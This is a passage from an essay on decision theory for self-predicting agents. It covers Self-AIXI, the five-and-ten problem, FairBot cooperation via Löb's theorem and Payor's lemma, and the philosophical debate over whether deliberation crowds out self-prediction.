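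These results hold only in the limit, and the agent considers only the reward in the current round. It also needs slightly more computing power than its hypotheses do, so it can't be one of them. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, but they can also learn many other patterns of play, so neither agent can conclude from the theory that they will cooperate.

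### Agents that learn what they themselves will do

An agent that has watched itself act for long enough can predict its own behaviour from experience. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces an agent based on this idea, called Self-AIXI. The original AIXI plans by searching through every possible future. Self-AIXI instead keeps a weighted list of environments it might be in and another of policies it might be following. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that made that action likely. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards behave as it predicts.

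Catt and colleagues proved that the expected reward of Self-AIXI approaches that of AIXI. They assume that the true environment and the agent's own policy are among those the agent considers. Their proof also requires a technical condition on how the agent would fare after actions it doesn't normally take, which they conjecture but don't prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls some of their assumptions unjustified and proposes making Self-AIXI take a random action now and then. It proves that the agent then comes close to optimal behaviour. So an agent that learns about itself by prediction still needs exploration to learn about the actions it avoids.

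*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows how to use reflective oracles to satisfy the assumption about the agent's own policy. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI resembles human planning, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

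Self-AIXI is still a dualistic agent. Because its two lists are separate, it learns nothing about its environment from its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct alternative, an agent they call joint AIXI, which uses a single universal predictor for the whole history of actions and observations. Others had usually assumed without proof that this wouldn't work. Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than anything its predictor considers, so its own actions may follow a pattern the predictor can't learn. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

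In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, each observation just repeats the preceding action. For some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never reliably learns this, while AIXI's usual predictor, which takes actions as given and predicts only observations, does. The failure is partly technical, because the universal predictor assigns some probability to the history stopping. If it is rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, even against the adversary. It is not known whether rescaling helps in environments with chance. It is also not known whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce one of the sequences on which its predictor fails, so the result doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail in practice.

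*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by giving the agent beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies both what the agent does and what happens to it. The agent updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations, so an action is evidence about the world. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, universes in which the agent and its twin behave alike are simpler to describe, so they start with more weight. Cooperating is then evidence that the twin cooperates, and the agent cooperates for the same reasons an EDT agent would.

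The main theorem about prediction requires that the agent's list of possible universes include the true one, which contains the agent itself. This is hard to arrange because adding the agent's policy to the list changes its beliefs, which changes its best policy, which may then not be on the list. The paper proves that there is a predictor for which the agent's best policy stays on the list, and which can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. With such a predictor, the agent's forecasts become accurate, including those about its own behaviour.

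But then the agent comes to know what it will do, and conditioning on any other action could again mean dividing zero by zero. The paper avoids this by requiring the agent to give every possible history some probability, and notes that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. This makes the conditional probabilities well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose that in every other universe on the list, the agent never takes the $10 at this point. Given that it takes the $10, it must conclude that it lives in the random universe, which now plays the role of the cosmic ray, and where taking the bill is as likely to bring nothing as to bring $10. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only histories that actually occur. Accordingly, the paper proves that each agent in a group of these agents acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs, and stronger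 conclusions need further conditions.

### Having done it before

Remembering what an action did has an advantage over proving what it would do. A spurious proof works because its "if" part is false. When an agent remembers taking the $10 and getting $10, the "if" part was true at the time, so the connection can't be vacuously true. The memory is available before the agent decides, and it bears on what is good about the option. By the working test, this is a reason an agent could recognise as its own, and it is much closer to what a person would say about a $10 bill than an argument that uses Löb's theorem. Even the auction resembles ordinary reasoning, because people commonly try advice that offers more than they are used to if they haven't yet found it wrong.

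But the agent is remembering a different occasion, and has to judge whether this one is relevantly similar. The security guard correctly remembers that stealing paid, but its experiments don't show whether stealing would pay now that the guard is considering it as a policy. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids this mistake because it tests an option in the same way it would choose it, but it must be able to choose many times and survive the failures. No agent can learn the consequences of an action this way if the action can be taken only once.

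A guarantee about the limit also gives no reason for any particular choice. An agent could take the $5 for the first million rounds and still satisfy every condition in the theory. Slepnev's proof-based agent takes one box the first time it faces Newcomb's problem because it can reason from the rules, as people often do when someone explains a game to them. The two methods can be combined, since a hypothesis in the auction can base its recommendations on a proof search. The agent then trusts a proof about an option to the extent that acting on earlier proofs from the same source led to the results they predicted.

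## Why does proof search seem unlike deliberation to the one deliberating?

A person who takes the $10 and leaves the $5 can explain that ten is more than five. A proof-based agent may also take the $10, but it chooses by searching for theorems about its own source code, and at least one of those theorems concerns something it will never do. Many readers of this work have felt that the agent isn't deliberating. They have several different complaints, though, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

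### Rejecting an option without looking at it

People normally turn down an option because of something about it, such as a job being too far away or a bill being too small. The agent that takes the $5 has no such objection to the $10, only a conditional that is true because it takes the $5.

Jessica Taylor explains in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that an agent that becomes sure of its action before it acts can make that certainty come true. The value of the other option doesn't matter. If the $10 bill were a check for a million dollars, the five-and-ten agent could go through the same steps and turn it down.

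The complaint also applies, less obviously, to agents that choose well. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* said that what Slepnev's agent would have received from an action it doesn't take "has no clear meaning" beyond the theorem its search found. The commenter doubted that this ever makes the agent choose badly, as long as the proofs are short enough to find. So the objection is to the agent's grounds for choosing, not its behavior. A person who leaves the $5 believes something about the $5, and it is hard to find that belief in the program.

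Taylor also points out that agents who know different things will disagree about material conditionals, which makes it hard for them to judge each other's actions. For an onlooker who knows that the agent takes the $10, every conditional of the form "if the agent takes the $5, then..." is true, so none of them helps in deciding whether the agent chose well. People can share ordinary reasons more easily, since a friend who knows which bill you took can still agree that the other one was worth less.

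### When the order of the search decides

In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Demski observed that the order of a proof search can determine which bill the agent takes. This is awkward for a programmer and even stranger from the agent's standpoint.

The order in which people consider options affects their choices too. A diner may pick the first dish on the menu that sounds good and never read the rest. But the order of the menu doesn't change the food. If the diner finds out that the order determined their choice, they can go back and compare the dishes.

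The five-and-ten agent can't correct itself in this way. If its programmer had swapped two lines of code so that it looked first for a proof that the $10 is better, it would have found one and taken the $10, and different conditionals would have been true. The agent has no sign of this, because the conditional it relied on is true and checking it again only confirms the choice.

### A decision that arrives as a discovery

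Another commenter on Slepnev's post noted that when the agent proves that taking one box implies a million dollars and then takes one box, it in effect shows that the million was a logical consequence of the world program from the beginning. The commenter quoted Scott Aaronson's remark about Löb's theorem, "You had the mojo all along." If the outcome was always a theorem, the agent seems to discover what it does rather than decide it.

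The complaint is strongest against the agent that takes the $5, because this agent does whatever it proves it will do. A commenter on Demski's *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) calls such a rule "harmful fatalism" when the outcome is bad, and describes a version without proofs. Suppose a prediction market gives a high probability to some terrible event, and the people who could prevent it go along with it because it is so probable. The event then happens as predicted, but these people have let the forecast replace a decision.

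### Knowing less about oneself

Perhaps people avoid these troubles because they don't reason about their complete selves. Davidmanheim, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, argues that we use a simplified model of ourselves and do so very well, at least when we make the effort.

In his example, it is 10 p.m. and a writer has a five-page report due at 10 a.m. that will take about five hours. Going to bed at 1 a.m. and getting up at 8 would leave too little time. Writing until 3 a.m. would produce a bad report and an exhausted writer. The writer knows some sleep would help and considers sleeping from midnight to 3. They also know they reason worse at 1 a.m. than at 10 p.m., so they should decide now. Then they remember they have to study for a test, and three hours of sleep would ruin the next day. In the end they work a little, sleep from 12:30 to 5:30, finish the report, hand it in and take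 a nap.

The writer has reasoned about their own reasoning and compared several plans, only one of which they will follow, without any problem. Their model of themselves includes how quickly they tire and how well they think at night, but not which alarm time they will choose, so it can't rule out any of the plans and gives a sensible forecast for each. Davidmanheim adds that the model draws on other people's experience. The writer never considers staying up all night and then driving to hand in the report, because they have heard what happens to exhausted drivers.

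Ian Televan gives a similar account of his own thinking. He imagines choosing A and getting 10, then choosing B and getting 0, so he chooses A. If he thought harder about B, he would notice that someone determined to get the most would never choose it, which makes the imagined situation impossible. He writes that he doesn't notice this because he is "selectively blind" to certain details. If he did notice, he would still be left with A, the right choice.

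Demski replied that many people share this intuition, and that the problem is then to formalise how to be selectively blind in a way that reliably gives good results. This is hard because an agent that ignores everything about itself has no trouble with the two bills, but in the twin prisoner's dilemma it also ignores the fact that its twin reasons as it does. People somehow know which facts about themselves to ignore. Televan's last step also depends on luck, because someone who had become convinced that they would choose B could find A impossible by the same reasoning, and would be left with B.

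### Why search for this kind of "if"?

Taylor has a more basic doubt about whether good decisions require looking for material implications between actions and outcomes, as proof-based agents do. Taylor has proposed using linear logic, which treats an action as something the agent can use up, so that the logic itself includes the connection between an action and its outcome.

Many philosophers would share the doubt. *The Material Conditional Is Sufficient to Model Deliberation* reports a widespread view among them that deliberation needs subjunctive conditionals. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, for example, wrote that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. The paper itself argues that the material conditional is enough.

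Reading "if" as a material conditional is more plausible than the five-and-ten problem makes it look. On this reading, "If I take the $10, I get $10" means "either I don't take the $10, or I get $10". This is useful to someone who hasn't yet decided, because it rules out taking the bill and ending up with nothing. It becomes useless only if their reason for believing it is that they won't take the bill.

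So the ground for the conditional matters, but the five-and-ten agent ignores it and uses only the two payoffs in the proof it finds. It treats a proof that works through the text of the universe the same as one that relies on Löb's theorem, although only the first has anything to do with money. When people weigh an argument for doing something, they usually care about its reasoning, and they would reject an argument that began by assuming they had already made up their minds.

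An agent could in principle inspect its proofs and discard the bad ones if it had a test for which steps concern the world and which concern the agent. An embedded agent has no such test, because no boundary separates it from the world it models.

### A bad description of people can still be a useful warning

Demski grants, in the exchange with Televan, that the five-and-ten program isn't a very good description of how people would reason about the two bills, but defends it as a lesson about design.

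Demski and Garrabrant defend unrealistic models more generally with a story about a theorist and a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would ever run the theorist's model because it would take far too long. The theorist answers that the model is meant to help us understand something that will also matter in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant agree with the theorist. They study agents that know their own actions because the case exposes a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, not because they expect real machines to get stuck on this. The confusion arises even when an agent knows everything about its world and only has to take the larger pile of money.

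They add that the feature that makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing we want to understand. Physicists can leave friction out of a model of a sled on an icy hill, because the sled slides down for the same reason with or without it. But a model of a proof-based agent with unlimited time leaves out the agent's ignorance of much of its own program, and that ignorance may be part of what makes deliberation possible. If so, the idealised agent lacks something that a person choosing between two bills needs in order to deliberate.

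But Demski and Garrabrant also argue that agents with limited reasoning power can run into the same trouble, so we can't blame the idealisation alone. This makes their defence a convincing case for doing the research. From it, the programmer learns not to build an agent that acts on any true conditional it can prove. The defence doesn't give the agent that takes the $5 a better reason for taking it, and it isn't meant to.

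### What an open option is like from inside

A more ambitious reply is that deliberation is search, and that it seems like something else only because we are used to doing it but not to describing it. Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) tries to explain the word "could" without using "can", "possible" or "choose".

Yudkowsky starts with some of the earliest AI programs, which were simple planners. A programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another. One method, forward chaining, keeps a growing collection of states reachable from the start. If the planner can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. It only marks these places as reachable, and doesn't go anywhere until it finds a route to the goal.

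Yudkowsky thinks people have an instinctive planning algorithm that does much the same, and that its "reachable" label feels from inside like being able to do something. The algorithm has to mark every basic action as reachable from the start, since otherwise it would have nothing to search. When people hear that the world is deterministic, they take this to mean all actions except one are impossible. That conflicts with the labels, so determinism seems to them to leave no room for choice.

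When a planner labels an action as one it "could" take, that label is part of its search and doesn't have to match what is physically possible. A person standing at the edge of a cliff can truthfully say "I could jump if I wanted to", even if it is physically impossible that they will want to. The planner also can't skip the search and just return the action it is going to return, because it first has to suppose that it returns A and work out what follows, then do the same for B. Only one of these suppositions is true, and the planner can't know which until it has finished.

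The idea comes from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*. According to a forum summary, we may know that an object is blue, egg-shaped, furred and so on, and still feel unsure whether it is really a "blegg". The feeling may come from a part of the brain that represents the category separately from the features, and it can arise even if there is no further fact about the object. *How some algorithms feel from inside*, a forum post that collects uses of the phrase, applies it to choice: "Free will is how an action-chooser feels from inside".

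McCarthy (2002) had reached a similar view. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* proposes that a deterministic mechanism can generate options by using a nondeterministic theory as a computational tool. It attributes the sensation of freedom to our ability to observe the stage at which the options have been laid out. Gary Drescher develops a view of this kind in the book *Good and Real* and gave a short version in the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. Drescher imagines a simulated creature that gets fruit if it moves right and falls off a cliff if it moves left. The program fixes everything the creature will do, but the creature still does better if it works out what would happen in each case than if it concludes that there is no point in doing anything. To Drescher, saying that the creature doesn't really choose because the outcome was already fixed is like saying that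 a computer doesn't really add up a list of numbers because the sum was already fixed.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the agent only discovers its action. If deciding is a computation, its result is determined in advance, but nobody gets the result without doing the computation, so the agent isn't looking up a choice recorded elsewhere. Slepnev agreed with Yudkowsky's account and accepted, in the comments, that the 2010 agent can be seen as a formalization of it.

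The account is a weaker answer to the other complaints. The agent that takes the $5 also searches before it acts, and it has ruled out neither bill until it finds the spurious proof. Both bills are reachable for it by Yudkowsky's standard, just as they are for an agent that takes the $10. So an agent can have open options without comparing them on sensible grounds.

Yudkowsky's planner also starts with information that a proof-based agent has to find, because its programmer has already told it which state each action leads to. In that respect it is like Alexei and not like Emmy. Drescher openly acknowledges this gap. The talk relies throughout on what Drescher calls the "would be-if" relation, but it doesn't supply the theory of that relation that a fully convincing case would need.

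Such a theory would have to handle hard cases like Drescher's. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and only some possible states of the universe a billion years ago lead to Drescher's right hand being up now. If Drescher wants the past state to have been one of those, raising the hand is enough. This doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but if the hand were down, the past state would have been a different one.

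In a harder version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if a simulation shows that the agent, after seeing the million, would leave behind the $1,000 in the other. Drescher holds that an agent that sees the million should still take only that box, because if it took both, the million box would have been empty, even though the agent can see that it isn't. Drescher admits that this advice is shockingly counterintuitive, and few people would find the reason for it through introspection.

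A proof can guide a choice in a familiar way, so proof itself isn't what makes the reasoning unfamiliar. *Possibility and Could-ness* includes a puzzle in which we may cover any one of several boards with dominoes. Each board has one square missing, which leaves 24 squares for 12 dominoes. Instead of trying one arrangement after another, we can color the squares grey and yellow in a pattern that makes every domino cover one of each. Only one board has equal numbers of both colors, so the others can't be covered. This argument is about the boards, not the person choosing, so anyone who follows it has a reason to leave those other boards alone.

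*How an algorithm feels*, a LessWrong reference page, argues that "An algorithm does it!" explains nothing and calls for a detailed, step-by-step account, which proof-based decision theory provides. Describing deliberation as a search restores the agent's sense of having several options. But only the individual steps show whether the agent has a reason to prefer one option, and some of those steps are of no use to it.

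### FairBot

Strange steps in a proof might become familiar if someone put them into ordinary words. Cooperation is the usual test case, where proofs about oneself are useful. Drescher argued that two competent reasoners in a prisoner's dilemma can expect each other to reach the same answer, much as you can predict someone's answer to a sum by adding the numbers yourself. But he knew of no satisfactory account of people who reason imperfectly.

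FairBot, from the 2014 work on robust cooperation, replaces the assumption of equal competence with a proof. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) describes it as an entrant in a tournament of one-round prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It therefore cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get more by defecting.

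When one FairBot meets another, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let x mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and y mean "the second FairBot cooperates". Their programs give

x ↔ □y and y ↔ □x.

1. Suppose it is provable that both cooperate. Then x and y are each provable.
2. Since y is provable, the first FairBot cooperates. Since x is provable, so does the second.
3. So if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
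4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof about the other, and they cooperate.

FairBot's rule is easy to accept as a reason. People do say "I'll cooperate because I know you will," and the decision ought to depend on what the opponent will do. Step 4 is odd because the FairBots start with no evidence of each other's goodwill and learn that the other will cooperate from a theorem whose proof uses a specially constructed sentence about its own provability.

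### An invitation to a party

Andrew Critch tries to make this argument feel natural in *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language*. Critch calls a statement "implicit" if it follows from things you know. You hope for an invitation to a party, and the host sends you this message:

If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited.

The message implies that you're invited, although it doesn't seem to settle anything. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited." Suppose S is implicit. Then you can work out that it is, and this fact together with S shows that you're invited. So you're implicitly invited, and by the host's message you're invited. This shows that if S is implicit, you're invited, which is what S states. You have therefore derived S from things you know, so S is implicit and you're invited.

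Critch warns that this isn't a theorem about people. Human reasoning isn't perfectly rational in any precise sense, so someone could accept every premise and still doubt the conclusion.

The retelling makes each step intelligible, and it shows that the argument needs only a language that can describe its own inferences, not arithmetic. The conclusion seems acceptable here, even though the invitation brings itself about, because hosts have the authority to invite people by saying so, and this host chose to let an implicit invitation count as a real one.

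We can test this by changing the message to "If it's implicit that you'll take the $5, then you'll take the $5." The same steps lead to the conclusion that you'll take the $5, but you could follow all of them and still ask what was wrong with the $10. Ordinary words make the argument easier to understand without making it a reason to take the $5.

### Payor's lemma

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, Critch replaced Löb's theorem with a simpler result due to James Payor. Payor's lemma states that if a system proves

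□(□x → x) → x,

then it proves x. The proof takes four lines:

```
1.  □x → □(□x → x)    any proof of x also proves "if x is provable, then x"
2.  □x → x            from line 1 and the assumption
3.  □(□x → x)         because we have just proved line 2
4.  x                 from line 3 and the assumption
```

The proof of Payor's Lemma doesn't need to construct a self-referential sentence, because the assumption about x already contains the circularity. By Critch's count, proving group cooperation this way takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for a proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The lemma also requires less of the logic. It uses the rule that if the system proves A, it also proves that A is provable, and the rule for combining proofs, but not the third condition behind Löb's theorem, that the system can prove □A → □□A. As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the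 Payor's Lemma* points out, the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, including many logics of knowledge and belief.

Critch then put the lemma into words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023). Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates".

| Formula | What it means for the group |
|---|---|
| □x | The group has verified that it will cooperate. |
| □x → x | The group is trustworthy: if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. |
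| □(□x → x) | The group has verified that it is trustworthy. |
| □(□x → x) → x | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. |

A group is trustworthy in this sense if it would cooperate once it had verified that it would. This isn't automatic, since a verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. Now suppose the group would cooperate once it had verified that it was trustworthy. If it verified that it would cooperate, it would thereby have verified its trustworthiness, so it would cooperate. The group is therefore trustworthy. It can verify this by going through the argument, so it cooperates.

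In Critch's theorem, three agents each check that the group is trustworthy before joining, and all three cooperate. Of the proofs in this literature, this one comes closest to something a person might think. People ask whether a group would keep to a plan once everybody was counting on it, and they join because they conclude that it would.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* makes the same case from introspection. It defines a new FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates whenever FairBot's own cooperation is provable. The post works out matches by drawing possible worlds, each representing what one player imagines about the other. When two new FairBots meet, the argument for cooperation is two worlds deep. The writer describes this as imagining you imagining me and then stopping, which "feels like the right depth". The original FairBot required going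 four worlds deep, which felt wrong to the writer.

The two FairBots are equivalent in provability logic. If the opponent provably cooperates, then the weaker conditional that the new FairBot looks for is also provable, so the new FairBot cooperates. Conversely, if the new FairBot cooperates, it has found a proof of its conditional. Arithmetic can verify that proof, so it proves that the new FairBot cooperates and that its cooperation is provable. Together with the conditional, this proves that the opponent cooperates. The new FairBot therefore cooperates exactly when its opponent provably does, which is the original rule. A follow-up post from July 2026 is titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

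This supports the retelling more than it undermines it. The same program has one justification that relies on a peculiar self-referential sentence and another that a person could easily work through in their head. So proof search seemed alien partly because of the choice of proof. An agent could cooperate for reasons it understands without changing what it does.

But the lemma works for every x, good or bad, so calling □x → x "trustworthy" makes it sound better than it is. Let x mean "everyone in the group defects". If the group would defect once it had verified that it would follow through on defecting, then by the same four lines it defects. The commenter who wrote about harmful fatalism makes this point by calling □x → x "hope", because an agent should be willing to act on its belief in x only if x is good. An agent that sets itself up this way endorses x, and the logic then ensures that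 x happens. The commenter compares the lemma to an assurance contract, in which people promise money to a project on condition that enough others do. Signing is easier than giving unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money. But people sign because they want the project, not because the contract would work.

Proofs can assure an agent of an outcome, but the preference for that outcome has to come from somewhere else. In a prisoner's dilemma, it comes from the programmer, who decides that the agent should look for cooperation. In *Comparing Payor and Löb*, Demski tries to make the preference part of the agent. The agent searches for what each action implies and takes the action with the most desirable implication it can find, which makes that implication come true. Demski calls this a "weird and spooky" way to describe the fairly intuitive idea of looking for actions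 with good consequences.

The description is accurate, but the procedure is more fragile than the intuitive version. People who are confident in Peano arithmetic are usually just as confident in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that it is consistent, and wouldn't expect a decision to depend on which one they use. But when two agents reason using Löb's theorem, that choice can determine whether they cooperate. The theorem also makes trusting one's belief in x equivalent to believing x, which is wrong for ordinary, uncertain beliefs. You can be confident that your estimate of the chance of rain is accurate and still think rain is unlikely.

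Demski thinks Payor's lemma is more likely to still work under uncertainty. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proves a probabilistic version for one particular logic, although its author later called the framing somewhat confused. Critch's agents need somebody to tell them in advance which action counts as cooperating. As of November 2025, Demski hadn't found a general decision procedure based on the lemma that could identify that action without being told, let alone choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

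## Can an agent deliberate and predict its own choice at once?

The five-and-ten agent gets into trouble because it can prove things about its own choice. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether you can even assign probabilities to your own choice while you are still making it. For example, while you are choosing between red and white wine for dinner, can you think that you will probably have the red?

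The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent can't predict a choice while making it, a view he summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". On his view, other people may still predict the agent's choice, and the agent may predict its own later choices. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions of the view. According to the weak thesis, an agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, it assigns them no probabilities at all, not even equal ones.

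### Spohn's principle

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's present options. To choose, an agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results. It then takes the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may" (quoted in Hájek, *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, 2016). Spohn saw no sense in assigning such a probability, since neither the agent's choices nor its preferences would reveal it.

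The principle seems to threaten EDT, which relies on probabilities conditional on acts. If those are ratios, they need a probability for the act, and the agent risks dividing zero by zero. Rabinowicz replies that an agent may have a probability for a consequence given an act without having one for the act. But other beliefs can easily fill the gap. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions: 99% of people who take one box had that forecast, 99% of people with that forecast take one box, and the same goes for two boxes. Let a be the probability that the agent takes one box, and b the probability that the predictor forecast this. Then

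a = 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)

b = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a)

and the only solution is a = b = ½. The agent's beliefs about the predictor have committed it to a probability for its own choice. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, concludes from a similar derivation that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem.

Spohn also argued that bets can't measure the probability of one's own act. Normally, if you would pay up to $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, you think rain is 70% likely. But a bet on your own act can also give you a reason to do it. Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent that prefers act B to act A but would switch to A for a profit of more than 4. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, the profit is 5, so the agent buys it and does A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of price to prize is the same, but the profit is only 2, so the agent refuses.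 The agent's choice depends on the profit, so the ratio doesn't measure how likely it thinks it is to do A.

### Levi's betting argument

Levi used bets to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose an agent is choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it takes the $10. At a price of 99 cents, the agent's total gain would be:

| | Buys the ticket | Doesn't buy it |
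|---|---|---|
| Takes the $10 | $10.01 | $10.00 |
| Takes the $5 | $4.01 | $5.00 |

The argument has four premises.

1. The agent controls both the purchase and the choice of bill, so it is choosing among four packages. Buying the ticket and taking the $10 is the best package at any price below $1, and at exactly $1 the agent loses nothing by it. So it should be willing to pay up to $1.
2. An agent's probability for an event is the highest fraction of the prize it would pay for such a ticket. So the agent gives taking the $10 probability 1 and taking the $5 probability 0.
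3. An agent can choose only among options that it regards as serious possibilities. The agent is certain it won't take the $5, so the $5 isn't an option.
4. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an available option. In this case they have nothing to rule out, because the only option left is the best one.

The same reasoning applies to every choice between a better and a worse option. Levi keeps the fourth premise by giving up the assumption that the agent had probabilities for its options.

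The third premise is Levi's version of the weak thesis, and it requires certainty, which is stronger than probability 1. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to do so. In the betting argument, the agent would pay the full $1, so Levi takes the agent to be absolutely certain.

Levi doesn't claim that assigning probabilities to one's own options is contradictory. An agent could have such probabilities if they played no part in its bets or expected payoffs, but then they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

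### Which premise to reject

Rabinowicz first objects to the last step of premise 1. The agent would accept the package of paying $1 for the ticket and taking the $10, but that doesn't mean it would pay $1 for the ticket on its own. At that price the agent can't profit from the ticket, and it loses $1 if it takes the $5. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes.

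Levi replied that this doubt doesn't apply to the example. If the agent can choose the whole package, it can be sure of carrying it out. If it is deciding only about the ticket and doesn't control the bill, it isn't deliberating about the bill, so Levi doesn't object to predicting it.

Rabinowicz's more important objection is to premise 2. He accepts that an agent has no betting rate for its present options, because offering it a bet changes what it is likely to do. He concludes that probabilities aren't always betting rates. Hájek rejects the same premise. You may be confident that you will fall asleep tonight, he argues, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so might keep you awake. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat this as a general fault in using bets to define belief.

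Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't influence the choice. The agent agrees to either buy or sell the $1 ticket at a stated price, whichever the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. A cautious agent that thinks it is 70% likely to take the $10 should accept only a price of 70 cents. At 60 cents it might have to sell, and at 80 cents it might have to buy, either way at an expected loss of 10 cents. The agreement gives it no motive to take either bill, because it doesn't know which side it will be on. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare.

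Hájek also rejects premise 3, because if you are certain you will choose the red wine, you can still choose the white. He adds that Levi has to assume that the agent is certain it will choose rationally, which even a rational agent may doubt. An agent that is certain of this may still not know which option is rational, since it is deliberating to find that out. An ideal reasoner that saw the answer immediately wouldn't need to deliberate, and the thesis would then have to be that "rationality crowds out deliberation".

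The strong thesis would also leave gaps in other beliefs. Suppose you have a twin who faces the same decision, and you are sure the twin will choose as you do. If you can't have a probability for your own choice, you can't have one for your twin's. So when you start deliberating, you have to give up both probabilities, although you have learned nothing that counts against them.

James Joyce also rejects premise 2. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his remark that the betting problem shows only that an agent's probabilities for its own acts are "difficult to measure". Joyce agrees with Spohn that these probabilities shouldn't affect how the agent evaluates its options, since "I will probably do it, so I should" is always a bad argument. But an agent can avoid that argument and still have these probabilities, as long as it leaves them out when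 it calculates each option's expected value. Joyce thinks we need them to explain how an agent's decision leads to action. An agent in control believes that if it decides to take the $10, it will take the $10, so any belief about what it will decide gives it a belief about what it will do.

### Epistemic freedom

Joyce's account draws on David Velleman's idea of epistemic freedom. Beliefs should normally follow the evidence, and wanting a sunny day is no reason to expect one. But suppose you know that you will have whichever wine, red or white, you believe you will have. Then either belief will be correct if you hold it, so you may adopt whichever you like, whatever evidence you had beforehand.

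In Joyce's model, an agent's confidence that it will decide on an act rises and falls with how attractive the act seems, and the agent has decided when it becomes certain. Letting attractiveness determine confidence would be wishful thinking for ordinary beliefs, but it is legitimate here because each increase in confidence makes the act more likely and so provides evidence for itself.

The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem is also self-fulfilling. But Velleman's freedom requires a choice among self-fulfilling beliefs. In Joyce's model, the agent's preferences determine which one it adopts, whereas in the five-and-ten program, the rule for acting on proofs determines this, regardless of how much money the agent will get. So whether a self-fulfilling belief does harm depends on whether the agent's preferences influence which belief it adopts.

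Liu and Price point out that being self-fulfilling isn't enough to explain why a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what it will do. Suppose each face of a coin reads "This face has come up." The sentence we see after a toss is always true, but we can still have evidence about the toss beforehand, and we aren't entitled to ignore it.

### Looking through the question

Liu and Price defend Levi's thesis in a restricted form. In 1926 Frank Ramsey defined degrees of belief by an agent's choices among gambles. Liu and Price compare these choices to a bank of switches that the agent controls. How the agent sets the switches shows what it believes about the world. But a gamble on the position of one of the switches shows nothing about belief, because it only rewards the agent for setting that switch one way. So within Ramsey's model, an agent has no degree of belief about what it is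 now choosing, though it may have one about its future choices.

Liu and Price also show that the thesis easily fails in other models. Suppose an agent carries a digital assistant that uses the agent's purchases and restaurant reservations to estimate what the agent will do next. If we count the assistant's estimates among the agent's own beliefs, the agent has probabilities for its present options. Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce thinks an intention involves a kind of belief, and Ramsey doesn't, but on both views a deliberating agent doesn't have to base its opinion of what it will do on past evidence.

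Liu and Price take their explanation for this from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not about your mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you consider what would be worth doing, and your answer gives you knowledge of your own future, which an observer could get only by studying your habits. Liu and Price think that when you deliberate, you stop being an observer of yourself, so evidence about your habits no longer bears on the question you are answering.

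The five-and-ten agent never makes this switch, because it uses a single search for proofs to answer both questions.

### What is the prediction about?

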